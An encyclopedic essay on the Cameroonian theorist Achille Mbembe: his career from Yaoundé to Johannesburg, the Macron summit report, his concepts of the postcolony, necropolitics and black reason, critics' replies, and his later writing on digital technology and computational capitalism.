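# Achille Mbembe: career, main ideas and the turn to digital technology

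## Education and career, from Cameroon to Johannesburg

Achille Mbembe, born in Cameroon in 1957, is a historian and political theorist at the Wits Institute for Social and Economic Research (WiSER) in Johannesburg. He became known for books on colonial violence and how African rulers continued to use it after independence. He has since broadened his work to include race, borders, damage to the planet and digital technology. Confavreux (2020), in *Africa*, introduced him as "arguably the most influential intellectual in Africa".

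People in several disciplines read Mbembe. In *Achille Mbembe*, Abadie and Metende (2024) borrow Descartes's image of knowledge as a tree to describe his work, with history as the root, political science as the trunk, and philosophy, anthropology and other disciplines as the branches. Mbembe began as a historian of one war in the forests of southern Cameroon, and much of his later theory grew out of that material.

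### Cameroon and its forbidden dead

Mbembe spent much of his childhood in Malandè, a village near Otélé in what is now Cameroon's Centre Region. At home his grandmother talked almost daily about the struggle against colonial rule. In an interview quoted in Africa Is a Country's *Achille Mbembe's Africa* (2010), he traced his childhood imagination to her stories. According to Pountougnigni Njuh's *Achille Mbembe et l'écriture de l'histoire contemporaine de l'Afrique* (2024), he was taught by Dominicans, joined a Catholic student movement and entered the University of Yaoundé in 1978.

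She was talking about the Union des populations du Cameroun (UPC), a party nationalists founded in April 1948 to demand immediate independence from France and the reunification of the French and British parts of the country. After July 1955 its secretary-general, Ruben Um Nyobè, hid in the *maquis*, the guerrillas' forest hideouts. The French authorities responded with political trials, torture, summary executions and massacres, according to Éduscol, the French education ministry's site for teachers. In Um Nyobè's home region, Sanaga-Maritime, the army forced civilians into "regroupment" camps.

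A colonial patrol killed Um Nyobè on 13 September 1958. Félix Moumié, another leader, died of poisoning in November 1960. In January 1971, eleven years after independence, a firing squad shot Ernest Ouandié on the orders of Cameroon's president, Ahmadou Ahidjo.

The authorities also tried to erase the memory of these men. Sonné (1997), in *Pourquoi les noms des grandes figures historiques des années 1950 sont-ils tabous*, describes how Cameroonians got into serious trouble for showing their portraits or saying their names in public until multiparty politics returned in February 1991. In 1976 the authorities arrested two hundred students, teachers and employees over pro-UPC leaflets and held them without charge or trial for at least four years. A radio journalist who marked the anniversary of Um Nyobè's death that September lost his airtime for more than six months.

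Mbembe ran into the same taboo in June 1981. He had written a master's thesis on violence in Bassa society in southern Cameroon and dedicated it to Um Nyobè. The teachers due to examine it took fright and withdrew, so he never defended it, though the university gave him the degree anyway. (Pountougnigni Njuh has him settling in Tanzania in 1980. Sonné's date for the thesis rests on Mbembe's own account, so the Tanzanian stay probably came later, or he moved back and forth.)

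The state had further wronged Um Nyobè after his death by refusing him a proper burial. This held Mbembe's attention, and he saw the same refusal in the fate of Moumié, Ouandié and a fourth leader, Osende Afana. He also had a family connection to these events. Syrotinski (2012) explains in *'Genealogical Misfortunes'* that Mbembe's aunt was the widow of a close associate of Um Nyobè who died at the same time as his leader. One of Mbembe's first major articles, *Pouvoir des morts et langage des vivants* ("The power of the dead and the language of the living") (Mbembe, 1986), was about the wanderings of nationalist memory in Cameroon.

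He has given two different accounts of this beginning. In an autobiographical essay of 1993, he focused on his village, Christianity and a long list of French thinkers who had influenced him. When he reworked the essay for the opening of *Sortir de la grande nuit* (2010), he cut the list and emphasized his family's tie to Um Nyobè's circle. Syrotinski interprets the revision as Mbembe placing himself in a line of anti-colonial writers. The account of how his family's dead led him to become a historian therefore owes something to hindsight. The 1981 dedication is better evidence, because he wrote it when doing so could put his degree at risk.

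### Paris and *La naissance du maquis*

Mbembe moved to Paris in 1982 to write a doctorate on the Cameroonian nationalist movement. He also took a DEA, a postgraduate diploma, in political science at the Institut d'études politiques, probably before he completed the doctorate. A DEA was normally the first step towards a French doctorate, and the policy site geopolitique.eu dates his studies in France to 1982–1986. Some biographies place the diploma after the doctorate, perhaps because his institute's staff profile, WiSER's *Achille Mbembe*, lists them in that order without dating the diploma. Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne awarded the doctorate in 1989, according to the Holberg Prize's *Achille Mbembe*. By then he was already teaching in New York.

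He also brought Um Nyobè's banned writings back into print, editing and annotating two collections published in Paris in 1984 and 1989. The full study, *La naissance du maquis dans le Sud-Cameroun (1920–1960)* ("The birth of the maquis in southern Cameroon"), followed in 1996, subtitled "a history of the uses of reason in a colony".

Mouralis (1996) describes the three stages of the 438-page book in a review, *MBEMBE Achille, La naissance du maquis dans le Sud-Cameroun (1920-1960)*. The first deals with the years between the world wars, when France governed most of the former German colony under a League of Nations mandate. Mbembe traces how officials redrew the old regions of the south, shifted the balance of power among them and hardened local identities. He then examines case by case how the inhabitants responded, some by opposing the new rules and others by using them for their own ends.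 The last stage covers the UPC and the campaign that began in January 1958 to "extirpate" it.

His evidence included nearly two hundred unpublished reports by administrators and missionaries, oral testimony he collected himself, and the private notebooks in which Um Nyobè wrote down his dreams until his death. With these sources, he could compare events with what the people caught up in them thought was happening.

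Mbembe found it hard to divide Africans under colonial rule into collaborators and resisters, as historians had usually done. A man might accept a chief's post or join an officially sponsored cooperative to earn money or get a hearing, without being loyal to the colonial state. People understood this partial acceptance in terms of kinship. They pictured themselves as the state's children, sometimes as its orphans or bastards, and thought it owed them an inheritance. They could tolerate colonial rule as long as it gave them a share of modern life, such as new trades and cash crops.

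The UPC broke with that bargain, though its leaders differed over means. Um Nyobè believed reform was possible within the French laws of 1946, while Moumié and Ouandié took a more populist line. Mouralis argues that even Um Nyobè's legalism went against the family bargain, because it replaced custom with rights. The movement had to give old words new meanings to express this, and Mbembe devotes a chapter to a UPC text in the Bassa language.

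In the review, Mouralis notes that colonial officials were fairly lenient with chiefs who embezzled taxes or diverted conscripted labour, and wonders whether they were anticipating the conduct of governments after independence. Mbembe's next major book, *On the Postcolony*, starts from a similar question. Abadie and Metende regard *La naissance du maquis* as the foundation for the rest of Mbembe's thought.

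### University posts and the return to Africa

The dates in this table follow WiSER's profile, except for the start at Wits.

| Years | Institution | Position |
|---|---|---|
| **Appointments** | | |
| 1988–1991 | Columbia University, New York | Assistant professor of history |
| 1991–1992 | Brookings Institution, Washington | Senior research fellow |
| 1992–1996 | University of Pennsylvania | Associate professor of history |
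| 1996–2000 | CODESRIA, Dakar | Executive secretary |
| From 2001 | WiSER, University of the Witwatersrand (Wits), Johannesburg | Professor |
| **Visiting positions** | | |
| 2001 | University of California, Berkeley | Visiting professor |
| 2003 | Yale University | Visiting professor |
| 2004–2005 | University of California, Irvine | Visiting professor |
| 2006–2011 | Duke University | Visiting professor |
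| 2012 | Harvard University | Visiting professor |

Geopolitique.eu dates Mbembe's time at Columbia to 1987–1990, but WiSER's dates are preferable because they come from his own institute and lead directly into his year at Brookings. WiSER gives no starting date for his time at Wits, but Confavreux says he has taught there since 2001. In a 2022 interview with TRT Afrika, Mbembe said he had been in South Africa for 22 years, which would mean he moved there in about 2000.

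Mbembe read a great deal during his years in the United States and was not entirely happy there. He told a Paris audience in 2016 that books covered so much of his bed in Pennsylvania that he had learned to sleep in very little space (Imorou, 2024, *Comment parler d'Achille Mbembe sans l'avoir lu ?*). In his 1993 essay, he wrote about Cameroon with both nostalgia and bitterness and called it a "non-country".

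Two years later he decided to return to Africa, though not to Cameroon. He later said in a lecture that he had wanted "to serve the continent" (Mbembe, 2025). In July 1996 he took charge of the Council for the Development of Social Science Research in Africa (CODESRIA), a pan-African body in Dakar that supports research, links scholars across borders and publishes their work. In 1997 its journal *Africa Development* published Sonné's article on the forbidden names, with a footnote about Mbembe's abandoned thesis defence.

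The post also drew him into cultural policy. A few months after Mbembe arrived, Prince Claus invited him to The Hague to help design a fund for culture and development. The Dutch government had given the prince 25 million guilders for it on his seventieth birthday. Mbembe was one of three Africans in a small, mostly Dutch group. He recalled that development agencies then valued culture mainly as a tool against poverty. The group discussed how far culture was an end in itself.

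WiSER, where Mbembe has been based since he left Dakar and has written most of his books, is an interdisciplinary institute for humanities and social science research at Wits. He and his colleague Sarah Nuttall edited *Johannesburg: The Elusive Metropolis* (2008). Mbembe also saw South Africa as a political example. He told TRT Afrika that the country had suspended a long race war, opened talks and recognised that the conflict had damaged everyone, including the oppressor. He later used this example to defend his own choices when they were attacked.

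Mbembe's relations with Cameroon got worse. The government, which regarded him as a dissident, decided not to renew his passport, and Senegal's president, Macky Sall, granted him a diplomatic one. In 2020, according to the preface to the SenePlus interview *La mémoire des luttes anticoloniales réveille des questions dérangeantes*, he had been trying to renew his Cameroonian passport for almost two years and could travel only on the Senegalese one. That year he dedicated his book *Brutalisme* equally to his "three countries", Cameroon, South Africa and Senegal.

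### The Ateliers, the Macron report and the foundation

Mbembe's first large public venture after CODESRIA was also based in Senegal. In 2016 he and the Senegalese economist Felwine Sarr started the Ateliers de la pensée ("workshops of thought"), a gathering in Dakar where writers, scholars and artists from Africa and its diaspora debate the continent's place in the world.

In a letter of 8 February 2021, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for a summit in Montpellier that would make a "radical break" with the 27 Africa-France summits before it, and he asked Mbembe to prepare it. Between March and July, Mbembe led a programme of more than 65 debates and meetings in twelve African countries and among the African diaspora in France. They addressed what he called the "big angry questions", which Carleton University's *France in Africa under Macron, Achille Mbembe* lists as French military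 intervention, the Francophonie (the community of French-speaking states), the CFA franc (the currency that several former colonies still use) and the control of natural resources. The programme resulted in Mbembe's October 2021 report, *Les nouvelles relations Afrique-France*.

Critics attacked the mission before Mbembe had finished it. The Cameroonian writer Gaston Kelman found him naive and said he should advise his own people on leaving the postcolony instead of advising its master. Africanews (2021) reported that the Senegalese novelist Boubacar Boris Diop spoke of a "bad joke". The SenePlus opinion piece *Non Achille Mbembe, ce n'est pas toi l'exorciste* likened the role to intellectual mercenary work. Mbembe said many friends had tried to talk him out of it. In April 2021, the hosts of a Cameroonian radio programme asked him whether France was using him, and the conversation broke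 down as he complained about the connection.

Diop made the objection most fully in an essay for a collective volume against the summit. In *The Montpellier Summit, the New Look of Françafrique*, he argued that Macron was an ordinary French president looking after his country's interests, who knew his job was to keep control of nominally sovereign African states by force or cunning. "Françafrique" is the usual name for that network of influence. If Diop is right, Mbembe's frankness in private hardly matters, because the summit would make France look open to criticism whatever he wrote.

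Mbembe answered that nobody makes history by suspicion alone and that people have to put themselves at risk. In remarks in SenePlus' *Achille Mbembe relève le défi de Macron*, he said that no one had expected anything to come of Nelson Mandela's talks with the apartheid government either. He later told TRT Afrika that he had said to Macron exactly what he had written in his books, and that Um Nyobè himself had asked for dialogue with the French.

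This is a good defence of his independence, and his record supports it, since he had earlier accused Macron of lacking imagination in Africa. It is weaker against Diop, because Mandela negotiated on behalf of a movement that could hold the other side to its promises, whereas the other side commissioned Mbembe, who had no such movement behind him. The comparison shows that talking to an adversary need not be betrayal, but it does not show whether these talks could bind France to anything.

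On 6 October 2022 Mbembe laid the foundations of the Innovation Foundation for Democracy at Wits. Lemiere, in *La pensee africaine indispensable pensee*, describes it as a sequel to the Macron report. The foundation is a pan-African organisation based in Johannesburg, and Mbembe directs it alongside his work at WiSER. He also stayed in contact with Macron after Montpellier, and in July 2022 he travelled with him to Cameroon, Benin and Guinea-Bissau. He said the pressing matter in Cameroon was how to prepare a peaceful succession to Paul Biya, who had then ruled for almost forty years.

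Biya was still in power in 2025, and Mbembe continued to criticise him. Moutila (2025) reported in *Achille Mbembe critique la marginalisation politique et l'exclusion au Cameroun* that Mbembe condemned the sidelining of the opposition politician Maurice Kamto that September, weeks before a presidential election. The following month, the Cameroonian novelist Calvin Djjouari replied to Mbembe's verdict on Biya's rule. In the full title of *Achille Mbembe face à l'ère de Biya*, Djjouari (2025) credits Mbembe with "intellectual lucidity" and charges him with an "excess of severity".

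In April 2026 he lectured at the Université de Montréal on his intellectual path and on politics "from below"; CÉRIUM published the transcript in November as *Conversation avec Achille Mbembe* (2026). On 24 June he was back in Dakar, as the foundation's director, for the opening of the third Assises africaines de la démocratie, a three-day forum on African democracy. He said there that Africa's main problem was the persistence of autocracy and despotism, as allAfrica reported in *Le principal défi africain n'est pas la démocratie* (2026). He also complained that talk of transforming the continent had narrowed to markets and merchandise, according to allAfrica's *Achille Mbembe plaide pour un discours intégral* (2026). He told the audience that people need dignity as well as food and clothing, and that anyone who governs them without their consent is a tyrant.

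## Colonial power, death and race in his main books

In *De la postcolonie* (2000), Mbembe turned from the struggle for independence to its aftermath, asking how African presidents governed and why the people they governed so often came out to cheer them. In later books he applied the same questions about lawless power to war, slavery and race.

### Commandement and the postcolony

In *Provisional Notes on the Postcolony* (1992), the article that became the book's third chapter in English, Mbembe defined a postcolony as a society that has recently emerged from colonisation and the violence that went with it. He also used the French colonial term *commandement* to cover the images and structures of power, the agents and instruments that enforce it, and a degree of rapport between those who give orders and those who must obey without discussion. Much of his argument depends on that rapport.

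He traces commandement back to conquest. In *On the Postcolony* (2001), the English edition, he argues that colonial sovereignty rested on three kinds of violence. In the first, conquerors seized a territory and made themselves the only judges of their own laws. The second was the language they used to justify the seizure, which appealed to necessity and a universal mission. The third maintained their authority through small acts of force, repeated in ordinary situations until they became part of a culture that state and society shared. For example, under the *indigénat*, a penal regime in France's colonies before 1945, officials could punish natives, but not colonisers, for a vast number of offences.

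Colonial rule departed from the principle of one law for all. Trading companies received almost royal rights to levy taxes, maintain troops and make treaties, and officials used the state's powers for private ends. Colonisers treated ruling Africans and "civilising" them as the same thing, so they could present forced labour as improvement. Mbembe calls this form of sovereignty circular, because its main purpose was to make people obey and it served no particular public good.

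African presidents inherited the impunity of colonial officials, but Mbembe thinks their knowledge of government came from several traditions, not just the French one. He also identifies a break with colonial rule. Colonial officials disciplined bodies to get work out of them, whereas governments after independence called people out to sing and dance. When President Abdou Diouf of Senegal visited Cameroon in October 1987, the organisers had forty-two dance troupes waiting at the airport for several hours.

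Officials could turn a minor event into a great occasion. On 5 October 1988, President Paul Biya came home after giving a short, unremarkable speech at the United Nations. The mayor of Yaoundé told shops to close from one o'clock, and traders filled the Avenue du 20 mai at his invitation.

People who attended such events also made fun of their rulers. Cameroonians turned the initials of the ruling party, the RDPC, into *redépécer*, "cut it up and dole it out". Togolese shouted party slogans but changed their tone slightly to make them obscene. The Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin had treated such humour as something ordinary people used against official culture. Mbembe replied that in the postcolony rulers and ruled shared it. Rulers flaunted their own appetites for food, drink and sex, so anyone who joked about the president's belly was describing him much as he presented himself. According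 to the London Review of Books' *The Pessimist's Optimist*, people laughed at the leader and also hoped to sit at his table one day.

Mbembe calls this relationship between rulers and ruled "conviviality", meaning life together at close quarters. The result, he says, is "mutual zombification", in which each side robs the other of vitality. When people laugh at the president, he loses some of his majesty but keeps his police and his money.

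On 20 May 1989, for example, the Cameroonian government decorated more than 3,000 people, awarding 481 gold medals, 1,000 dark red ones and 1,682 silver. At 8,500 to 11,500 CFA francs each, the medals alone cost about 30 million francs. Mbembe writes that almost every recipient was heavily in debt the next day, even though businesses contributed to their family parties. In his analysis, the medal turned an employee into a client, who received honour and access to favours and owed political compliance in return. People wanted the medals without being forced to. A man decorated on another occasion remembered staying up all night with his wife to talk about it.

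That man's story, like much of Mbembe's material on ceremonies, appeared in the *Cameroon Tribune*, the official newspaper, which had far more reason to report joy than resentment. The jokes are better evidence of what people thought, since no official would have made them up, but scholars disagree about what they meant.

In *The carnality of power*, Adebanwi (2022) accepts much of Mbembe's account but challenges its assumption that people laugh with power and not at it. He argues that an observer cannot tell from laughter alone whether people will resist or submit. Among other examples, he cites a 2008 cartoon by the South African cartoonist Zapiro, in which Jacob Zuma loosens his trousers while his political allies hold down a woman who represents the justice system. Zuma's party and its allies did not take this as shared fun and reported Zapiro to the Human Rights Commission.

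The London Review of Books cites a harder case from the political theorist Rahul Rao. The Ugandan academic Stella Nyanzi wrote deliberately obscene posts about President Yoweri Museveni, turning the graphic language of his government's campaign against homosexuality back on the state. The authorities arrested her in 2017 for "cyber harassment", and she went into exile in Germany.

Mbembe had partly allowed for such cases. He wrote in 1992 that a crowd might cheer a dictator one day and smash his idols the next, and he thought the question of whether a joke counted as resistance was secondary. He later told critics that the book avoids "the rhetoric of redemption" but "equally distances itself from the nihilism of despair and surrender".

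This answers the charge of despair, but it does not explain how an applauding crowd comes to revolt. Nyanzi's case suggests that it matters who is speaking and how openly. An insult from a named critic is much harder for a president to ignore than a joke hidden inside a party slogan, which lets everyone carry on as before. Still, Museveni stayed in power, roughly as Mbembe would have predicted.

His own evidence also includes open defiance. In January 1991 members of opposition groups tried to lay flowers at the site of Ernest Ouandié's execution. The governor told the population to stay at home, and soldiers seized the bouquet and arrested several people. Mbembe cites this as proof that the regime had lost all sense of proportion, but it also shows that some Cameroonians had stopped going along with its rule.

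Other scholars objected to his method. Weate (2003), in *Achille Mbembe and the Postcolony*, questioned the habit of treating every object of study as a "text" and thought Mbembe overlooked everyday resistance. Mbembe dismissed the critique as unimaginative and misleading. He had himself complained in the book's introduction that scholars reduced power to "discourses" and "representations" and forgot about taxes, forced labour and coercion. Even so, the chapter on ceremonies relies heavily on newspapers and novels. Catherine Coquery-Vidrovitch, who had supervised his doctorate, admired the analysis but found his general model somewhat removed from actual conditions.

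### Necropolitics

Some official ceremonies ended in death. At dawn on 28 August 1987, twenty-four soldiers shot two men on the road from Douala to Yaoundé. According to Mbembe, the men faced charges for minor crimes. The governor, a priest and a doctor attended, and a crowd of several hundred watched and applauded. Mbembe discussed this execution in 1992 and called power in the postcolony "an economy of death". He made death central to his theory in the essay "Necropolitics" (2003).

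The essay was partly a reply to the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used "biopower" for the techniques modern states use to manage the life of whole populations, such as public health measures and recording births and deaths. Mbembe argued that biopower could not account for places where life is subject to "the power of death". Necropolitics was his term for the use of weapons to destroy as many people as possible and to create "death-worlds", where vast populations live in conditions that make them "the living dead".

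His argument also draws on Carl Schmitt and Giorgio Agamben. Schmitt, a German jurist, defined sovereignty as the power to decide when to suspend the normal legal order. Agamben, an Italian philosopher, argued that this state of exception became the norm in the Nazi death camps, where it reduced people to "bare life". Mbembe answered that colonial rulers had long exercised power outside the law as a matter of course.

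The plantation was one of his main cases, and he had already described its legal basis in *On the Postcolony*. Until 1828, the law in Martinique, Guadeloupe and French Guiana recognised only two categories of people, free and slave. Planters could torture slaves, hire them out, resell them and take anything they had saved. The French Revolution had proclaimed equality before the law, but planters continued this plunder until 1848. A slave was alive and useful to the owner but had almost no protection from him.

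Colonial officials could treat natives similarly. One colonial tradition regarded the native as an animal or a tool, whose death mattered little, whether by suicide, murder or state killing.

Mbembe's modern example is military occupation, and he called the occupation of Palestine the "most accomplished form of necropower". His writing on Israel later caused a public dispute in Germany. The London Review of Books applies necropower to Gaza, arguing that even before the war Israeli policy went beyond subjugation to a regime of terror and death.

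*Necropolitics* (2019) is the English translation of *Politiques de l'inimitié* ("Politics of enmity", 2016). In it, Mbembe argues that liberal democracies have always depended on brutality that their citizens did not have to see, and that these democracies seem unable to exist without enemies. Abadie and Metende explain how, in his account, governments use national mourning after attacks to rally people against a faceless enemy. The police then look for this enemy among people who resemble him, using searches, detention and threats to remove citizenship. Mbembe uses the word "nanoracism" for the small jokes, slips and insinuations that humiliate people in daily life.

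In his 1976 lectures, Foucault had already argued that racism allows a state devoted to its population's life to decide who may die. He began with European states that claimed to protect their populations, so he had to explain why they killed. Mbembe started instead with plantations and conquered territories, where rulers had never made slaves or natives a comparable promise. He also drew attention to people whom rulers keep alive in conditions close to death.

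However, the concept of necropolitics covers too much. A planter lost property when a slave died, whereas the officials in Douala had no further use for the men they shot. Mbembe himself had separated colonial violence, which aimed at labour, from postcolonial violence, which did not, in 1992, but "necropolitics" covers both. He could reply, correctly, that all his cases involve rulers who suspend the law for some people and expose them to death. But calling a place necropolitical does not explain why its rulers kill or what might make them stop.

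He later qualified the language of living death. In *The Reason of Unreason*, a July 2017 conversation with the race theorist David Theo Goldberg, he said that "no death of social life actually occurred" among enslaved Africans. They kept creating language, ritual and memory, and never stopped wanting freedom. He thought this partly explained why plantation slavery differed from genocidal forms of colonialism.

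### Black reason and the becoming-black of the world

The two men had met to discuss *Critique de la raison nègre* (2013), published in English as *Critique of Black Reason* in 2017. In it, Mbembe asks how some people came to be "Black". He thinks the word never described a natural kind of person and that Atlantic capitalism produced the category.

Mbembe sees capitalism as both an economic system and a compulsion to sort. To extract value, traders and owners classify and measure things, decide which are equivalent, including which people are equivalent to which things, and discard whatever they consider worthless. By sorting Africans this way, they turned an imagined difference into a legal category and a social status, which made it possible to put a price on a person. Mbembe called the Black person, treated as a thing, "the burning fossil that fueled capitalism during its primitive era".

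Mbembe includes Africans among those who shaped the slave trade. African merchants and rulers used imported goods to gain clients and power, and the trade changed what people on the continent desired. Some soldiers whom slavers captured in African wars ended up in Haiti, where they helped lead the revolution.

"Black reason" includes both what others said about Black people to dominate them and what Black people said in response. Goldberg stressed that the responses were creative as well as defensive. He also described slaveholders' reasoning as a kind of mania, because they suspected every move their slaves made yet trusted them to cook their food and look after their children. Mbembe agreed that this was "the reason of unreason".

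He objects to responses that attack racism but keep its categories. According to the Holberg committee's prize citation, he argues that some Black critiques of race have unintentionally reproduced the idea of racial difference. He had made a related criticism of African thought in "African Modes of Self-Writing" (2001). Josias Tembo of the University of Pretoria writes that Mbembe saw dead ends in both nativism, the search for an authentic African identity, and Afro-radicalism, its Marxist and nationalist counterpart. He instead proposed an African self that people continually make through their own actions.

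In Mbembe's reading, Alexis de Tocqueville, the French author of *Democracy in America*, saw no future for a democracy shared by white and Black Americans and favoured sending Black people to Africa. He saw white freedom as indivisible, something whites could keep only at other people's expense. Mbembe finds a similar idea in certain strands of Afro-pessimism, a largely American school that sees the exclusion of Black people from humanity as permanent. He told Goldberg that a "hegemonic racism" and a "subaltern racism" share the fantasy of a freedom only for oneself, though he admitted that they "do not operate on the same plane".

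This comparison is unfair to many Afro-pessimists. Someone can believe that a racial order will last without wanting it to, and Afro-pessimists have never had the power to enslave or deport anyone. Mbembe's historical argument is stronger. If traders and lawmakers created the category, people can also abolish it. He points out that the Martinican poet Aimé Césaire embraced the word *nègre* all his life, but as a name for something he expected to leave behind.

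*Nègre* long meant a slave as well as a Black person, which helps to explain Mbembe's phrase *le devenir-nègre du monde*, the becoming-black of the world. He argues that capitalism recognises no limits, including the one between a person and a thing. The process that turned Africans into commodities "could be extended to more than just blacks". In 2017 he called this "a distinct possibility", and he has since developed the idea in his work on digital technology.

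Mbembe's thesis that the whole world is becoming black risks blurring the history of slavery. Atlantic slave owners held legal title to human beings and to their children, and could sell them. An underpaid worker or a migrant in a camp may suffer badly, but their employer or guard has no such title. The thesis also makes it harder to explain why some people still face racism and others do not.

Mbembe's own remarks suggest a narrower reading. He says the desire to be free is something in human beings "that can never be turned into an object". If even slaves never became things, the thesis must be about how powerful people treat others, and about methods they first used on Africans and may use again elsewhere. Historians could test that claim case by case. It would be wrong to say that everyone now shares the condition of the enslaved.

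The book's conclusion is about repair. Mbembe thinks recognition is not enough, because people can recognise that others exist without believing they owe them anything. Repair starts from the debt people owe to one another, to those who came before them and to those who will come after. He was thinking partly of African cities, where he always noticed people mending cars and shoes or adding to unfinished houses. The justice he wants includes redistribution, but he also wants to restore relationships. He said that "there is only one world" and that people have to share it.

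### *Out of the Dark Night* and the postcolonial label

In *Sortir de la grande nuit* (2010), published in English as *Out of the Dark Night* in 2021, Mbembe had already explored what a shared future might look like. After the bleakness of *On the Postcolony*, he wrote about how Africans could rebuild. Abadie and Metende say he describes people and cultures circulating and mixing across the continent, and calls the resulting form of modernity Afropolitanism, in contrast to pan-Africanism. Syrotinski finds that the book adds nuance to Mbembe's earlier account of the postcolonial African subject.

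Appadurai (2021), in *The Future of Postcolonial Thought*, reviewed it together with *On Decoloniality* by Walter Mignolo and Catherine Walsh. Mbembe, Mignolo and Walsh all think that colonisers did their worst damage in the realm of knowledge, by treating the people they ruled as outside reason. Mignolo and Walsh see a deep divide between decolonial thought and European ideas of progress and freedom, and they take Latin American Indigenous movements as their model. Mbembe thinks Europe and its former colonies are too entangled to separate their ideas in this way. He hopes that they can work out a more inclusive idea of reason and humanity together.

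Mbembe himself drew a similar distinction in his 2020 interview with Confavreux. Postcolonial writers such as Edward Said, Gayatri Spivak and Paul Gilroy study the encounter between different worlds and the mixture, imitation and resistance it produced. They favour a cosmopolitan world and distrust fixed identities. Decolonial writers, especially in Latin America, challenge "Western reason" itself. Their term "coloniality of power" covers both the exploitation of people and nature and the belief that only one kind of knowledge is valid. Mbembe did not want to treat these currents as completely opposed, because their authors are in dialogue.

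In the same interview, Mbembe said, "I make no claim to be a postcolonial theorist", though these descriptions make him sound like a postcolonial writer. The London Review of Books gives several reasons for his distance from the field. He thought its scholars reduced the history of whole societies to the trauma of colonisation, made people into victims, and then celebrated whatever they did as resistance. He disliked their emphasis on the difference between Europe and everyone else. He also thought they paid too little attention to violence among the formerly colonised, which he called the violence of "brother towards brother".

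Abadie and Metende report that Mbembe prefers to call his work "thought of the postcolony", to separate it from an established field in English-speaking universities. They also note similarities between his work and that field, including a refusal to look for a pure African essence.

His preference makes good sense for *On the Postcolony*, which is mainly about African rulers and their citizens. It is harder to justify for the later books on race and Europe, in which he has much in common with Gilroy. He has also defended postcolonial theory against French critics who accuse it of separatism. He told Confavreux that it belongs to a tradition of Western humanism, and that its authors want to extend that humanism to the whole planet.

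## How digital technology entered his thought

Mbembe's earlier books were about bodies that rulers taxed, sold or killed. In the mid-2010s he also began to discuss phones, platforms and data, and at first he was fairly hopeful about them.

### "Digital before the digital"

In *Afrocomputation* (Mbembe and Van der Haak, 2017), Bregtje van der Haak interviewed Mbembe about why Africans had taken so quickly to mobile phones and the internet. Mbembe answered that people in precolonial cultures constantly asked where the limits of the Earth, the body and the self lay. They treated tools and other objects as living things with powers of their own, which could help a person cross those limits. He thought the phone and the internet appealed to the same imagination.

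He also pointed to old habits of movement and mixing. African origin stories are full of migrations, the Senegalese practise Islam in their own way, and Zimbabweans were paying in dollars, rand and pounds. In his view, people used to turning one thing into another would find little strange about the internet.

The idea is older than the 2017 text. An English version of the conversation, van der Haak's *The Internet is Afropolitan*, appeared in the *Chimurenga Chronic* in May 2015. In it, Mbembe said that Africa was "digital before the digital" and that the philosophy of the new technologies was "more or less exactly the same as ancient African philosophies".

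He already had reservations in 2015, when he called the internet an electronic religion in the service of consumption and saw "the logic of dominion" in the expansion of Google and Facebook. The 2017 text is harsher. He describes Facebook there as a machine that extracts data and turns human attention into a commodity, and he says that capitalism mutilates the imagination. He may have grown more worried in those two years, or an editor may have cut these passages from the earlier version.

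### "Future Knowledges" and the replies to it

In 2016 Mbembe gave the Abiola lecture, "Future Knowledges", at the African Studies Association's annual meeting in Washington. He began with the recent protests at South African universities, including the campaign against a statue of the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes at the University of Cape Town. Mbembe shared the students' hope of decolonising the university but thought they lacked a theory of knowledge. In his view, a university could replace European books and staff with African ones without anyone there knowing what decolonised knowledge was.

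In *Decolonizing the Virtual*, Newell and Pype (2021) describe how Mbembe came to write about computers. He argued that knowledge was changing while people debated how to decolonise it. In his view, disciplines were merging, brain research was blurring the line between nature and culture, and a computational way of thinking was serving the market. He then returned to the mobile phone and offered African traditions as a guide to living with machines. He also wrote an essay with the same main title as theirs, and reworked parts of it for *Out of the Dark Night* (2021).

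Newell and Pype admired the lecture but disliked the word "precolonial" because it suggests a single African culture that outsiders had never touched, the opposite of the movement and mixing Mbembe had in mind. They also agreed with another contributor that he had neglected African thinkers, such as Mahmood Mamdani and Francis Nyamnjoh, who had long debated these questions.

In *Digitality and Decolonization*, Bernal (2021), an anthropologist who studies digital media, gave plainer reasons than Mbembe's for the popularity of phones. For many Africans the phone was their first personal digital device, whereas people in richer countries already had their own computers. Eritreans abroad took up the internet early because they had busy social and political networks to maintain. People everywhere also treat their phones as status objects and keep them close. Her explanation is better than Mbembe's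 because a researcher could check it by comparing people with and without busy social and political networks, while it is hard to see what evidence could count against his "archaic unconscious".

Bernal's main complaint was that Mbembe had left out who owns the technology. A few giant companies, mostly American, decide what people find online, and miners in Africa dig up the coltan used in phones while the profits go elsewhere. His optimism surprised her because he had written "Necropolitics". She asked what would happen when *commandement*, his term for unaccountable power of a colonial kind, was exercised through algorithms and digital surveillance.

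She pointed out that many African governments shut down the internet when people mobilise against them, that Eritrea's government keeps connections slow and hard to get, and that Ethiopia's had reportedly put spyware on the computers of Ethiopians in the United States. In 2015 van der Haak had asked Mbembe whether African dictatorships might come to rely on such technology, and he had doubted that they had "the means or the intelligence".

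Bernal's phrase "digital necropolitics" refers to something Mbembe had not described in the lecture. It fits her evidence only loosely, because the governments in her examples watch and silence people, which is closer to commandement than to deciding who may live and who must die. In the same forum, Newell develops Mbembe's comparison between digital and occult worlds differently. He likens smartphones to witches that drain their owners' wealth and vitality, though scammers can turn the same power against people in rich countries.

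### Computational capitalism

By the time these replies came out, Mbembe had taken up several of the same worries. On 30 November 2018 he gave an interview in Bergen to the Norwegian newspaper *Klassekampen*. Nilsen (2019) published it in English the following September as *Thoughts on the planetary*. Mbembe had substantially amended the transcript, so some of the wording may date from 2019.

He linked Rhodes to the technology companies. Slave plantations, colonial conquest and present-day extraction all depended, he said, on denying that humans owe anything to one another or to the living world, but the technology had changed. In "the age of the algorithm", a "computational capitalism" draws value from data, prediction and the capture of attention and desire, as well as from labour and raw materials. He said that "our mind and psychic life" had become its main raw material.

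Mbembe expected racism to change with it, as ways of sorting people by race came increasingly from data and calculation. He gave no example of such a system. Bernal mentions that Google's search algorithms can reflect the biases of the people who write them and of the data behind them. That supports a modest version of his claim, that new tools can reproduce old prejudices. His larger prediction, that computation would itself produce racial distinctions, would need cases to support it.

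He also applied to technology his thesis of the becoming-black of the world, according to which treatment once reserved for enslaved Africans is spreading to people in general. He said technology was threatening to turn everyone into "artefacts" and to make redundant much of the muscle power that capitalism had relied on.

A company that sells attention wants its users to stay online, but an employer has no further use for a worker whom a machine has replaced. Mbembe's example of the second situation was South Africa, where much of the population has no job although there is an enormous amount of work to do. He said that "the structure of the economy doesn't really need us all".

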